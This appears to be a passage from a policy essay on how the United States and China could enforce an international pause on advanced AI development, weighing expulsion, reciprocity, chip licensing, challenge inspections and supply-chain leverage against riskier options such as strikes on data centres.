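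The threat may also become harder to carry out covertly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Governments would then be left with missile strikes, an option Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. A president who would readily approve a computer virus might refuse to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and that country would know this.

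Scher and colleagues try to reduce the danger by having members agree in advance not to treat justified Protective Actions as provocations. This might help a coalition act together against a small state. But such a clause is unlikely to make a nuclear power accept an attack on its own soil, especially if that power denies having cheated.

### Why expulsion would not work

Expelling a violator defeats the purpose of an agreement that needs wide participation, as Brewster argued of climate treaties. Offering the violator aid or easier targets may work better. Brewster adds that fear of damaging their reputations can keep states from joining if they doubt they could meet their obligations.

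The problem is worse for AI, because one excluded country could be enough to create the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without other countries might last a couple of years. Neither country can therefore punish the other by excluding it from the limits, and looser limits would let the violator do more of what the agreement is meant to prevent.

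Members can withhold the benefits of belonging. Under the draft, only members could own or run large AI clusters, and a country that left would have to give up its own. Most countries import their chips, so this gives them a strong reason to stay. The reason is much weaker for the United States and China, which would have to enforce the rule against each other. Brewster's conclusion that reciprocity and retaliation may work better than reputation seems right for these two countries, provided they can find responses less dangerous than a new race or a military strike.

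### Making the threats usable

Reciprocity works best with small steps, because a state gains little by breaching one and the other side can safely respond in kind. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement gradually. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar systems. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would accept limits only after that. If one side stopped announcing its training runs, the other could stop too, and both could easily resume. These steps would also give the two countries a track record on AI, which they now lack. However, AI would keep advancing while they built it.

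Once limits were in force, governments would need responses to violations that were stronger than a formal complaint but milder than an attack. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could require operating licences signed by other states. If China refused an inspection, for example, the United States could decline to renew the licences for some of China's declared chips until it agreed. This would hurt only the violator, leave everyone else's limits in place and be reversible by signing new licences, so it would avoid both the collapse of the agreement and the problem of expulsion. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher alternative, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

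Licences would not affect hidden chips, and governments could abuse the licensing system. The United States and China have already used export controls to pressure each other, and either might withhold licences in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. To prevent this, the agreement would have to specify which breaches justified withholding licences, and for how many chips.

Frequent checks would make every response more effective. In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a rational government. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so states that feared a miscalculation would want a much better chance of detection. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause from about 19 months to almost 32. A limit on the total number of AI chips, which Aarne and Petrie think states could check by tracking the supply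 chain, would directly slow the process that ends the pause in Gan's model.

The draft's voting rule also needs changing, because no state should be able to veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. With only two countries on the council, it would be simpler to let each demand a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote. The draft already caps inspections at 20 in each country.

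Linking the agreement to other benefits would give both sides more to lose by breaking it. In Gan's model, if the two countries also commit to matching, verified safety research, the pause lasts about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less attractive. A country that is behind could also offer concessions to persuade the leading country to join.

Reputation could matter more in an agreement limiting advanced AI than in most security agreements because of the chip supply chain. When a state cheats on a treaty, the cooperation it loses from other partners usually does not grow with the treaty's stakes, but access to advanced chips becomes more valuable as AI does. Aarne and Petrie note that no country can yet make the most advanced chips on its own. If the countries that supply the machines, materials and factories refused to deal with a violator,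 its losses would grow along with the temptation to cheat. But the chips it already had would keep working, so the threat of a cutoff would deter a project that needed years of new supplies far better than one that could succeed in a few months.
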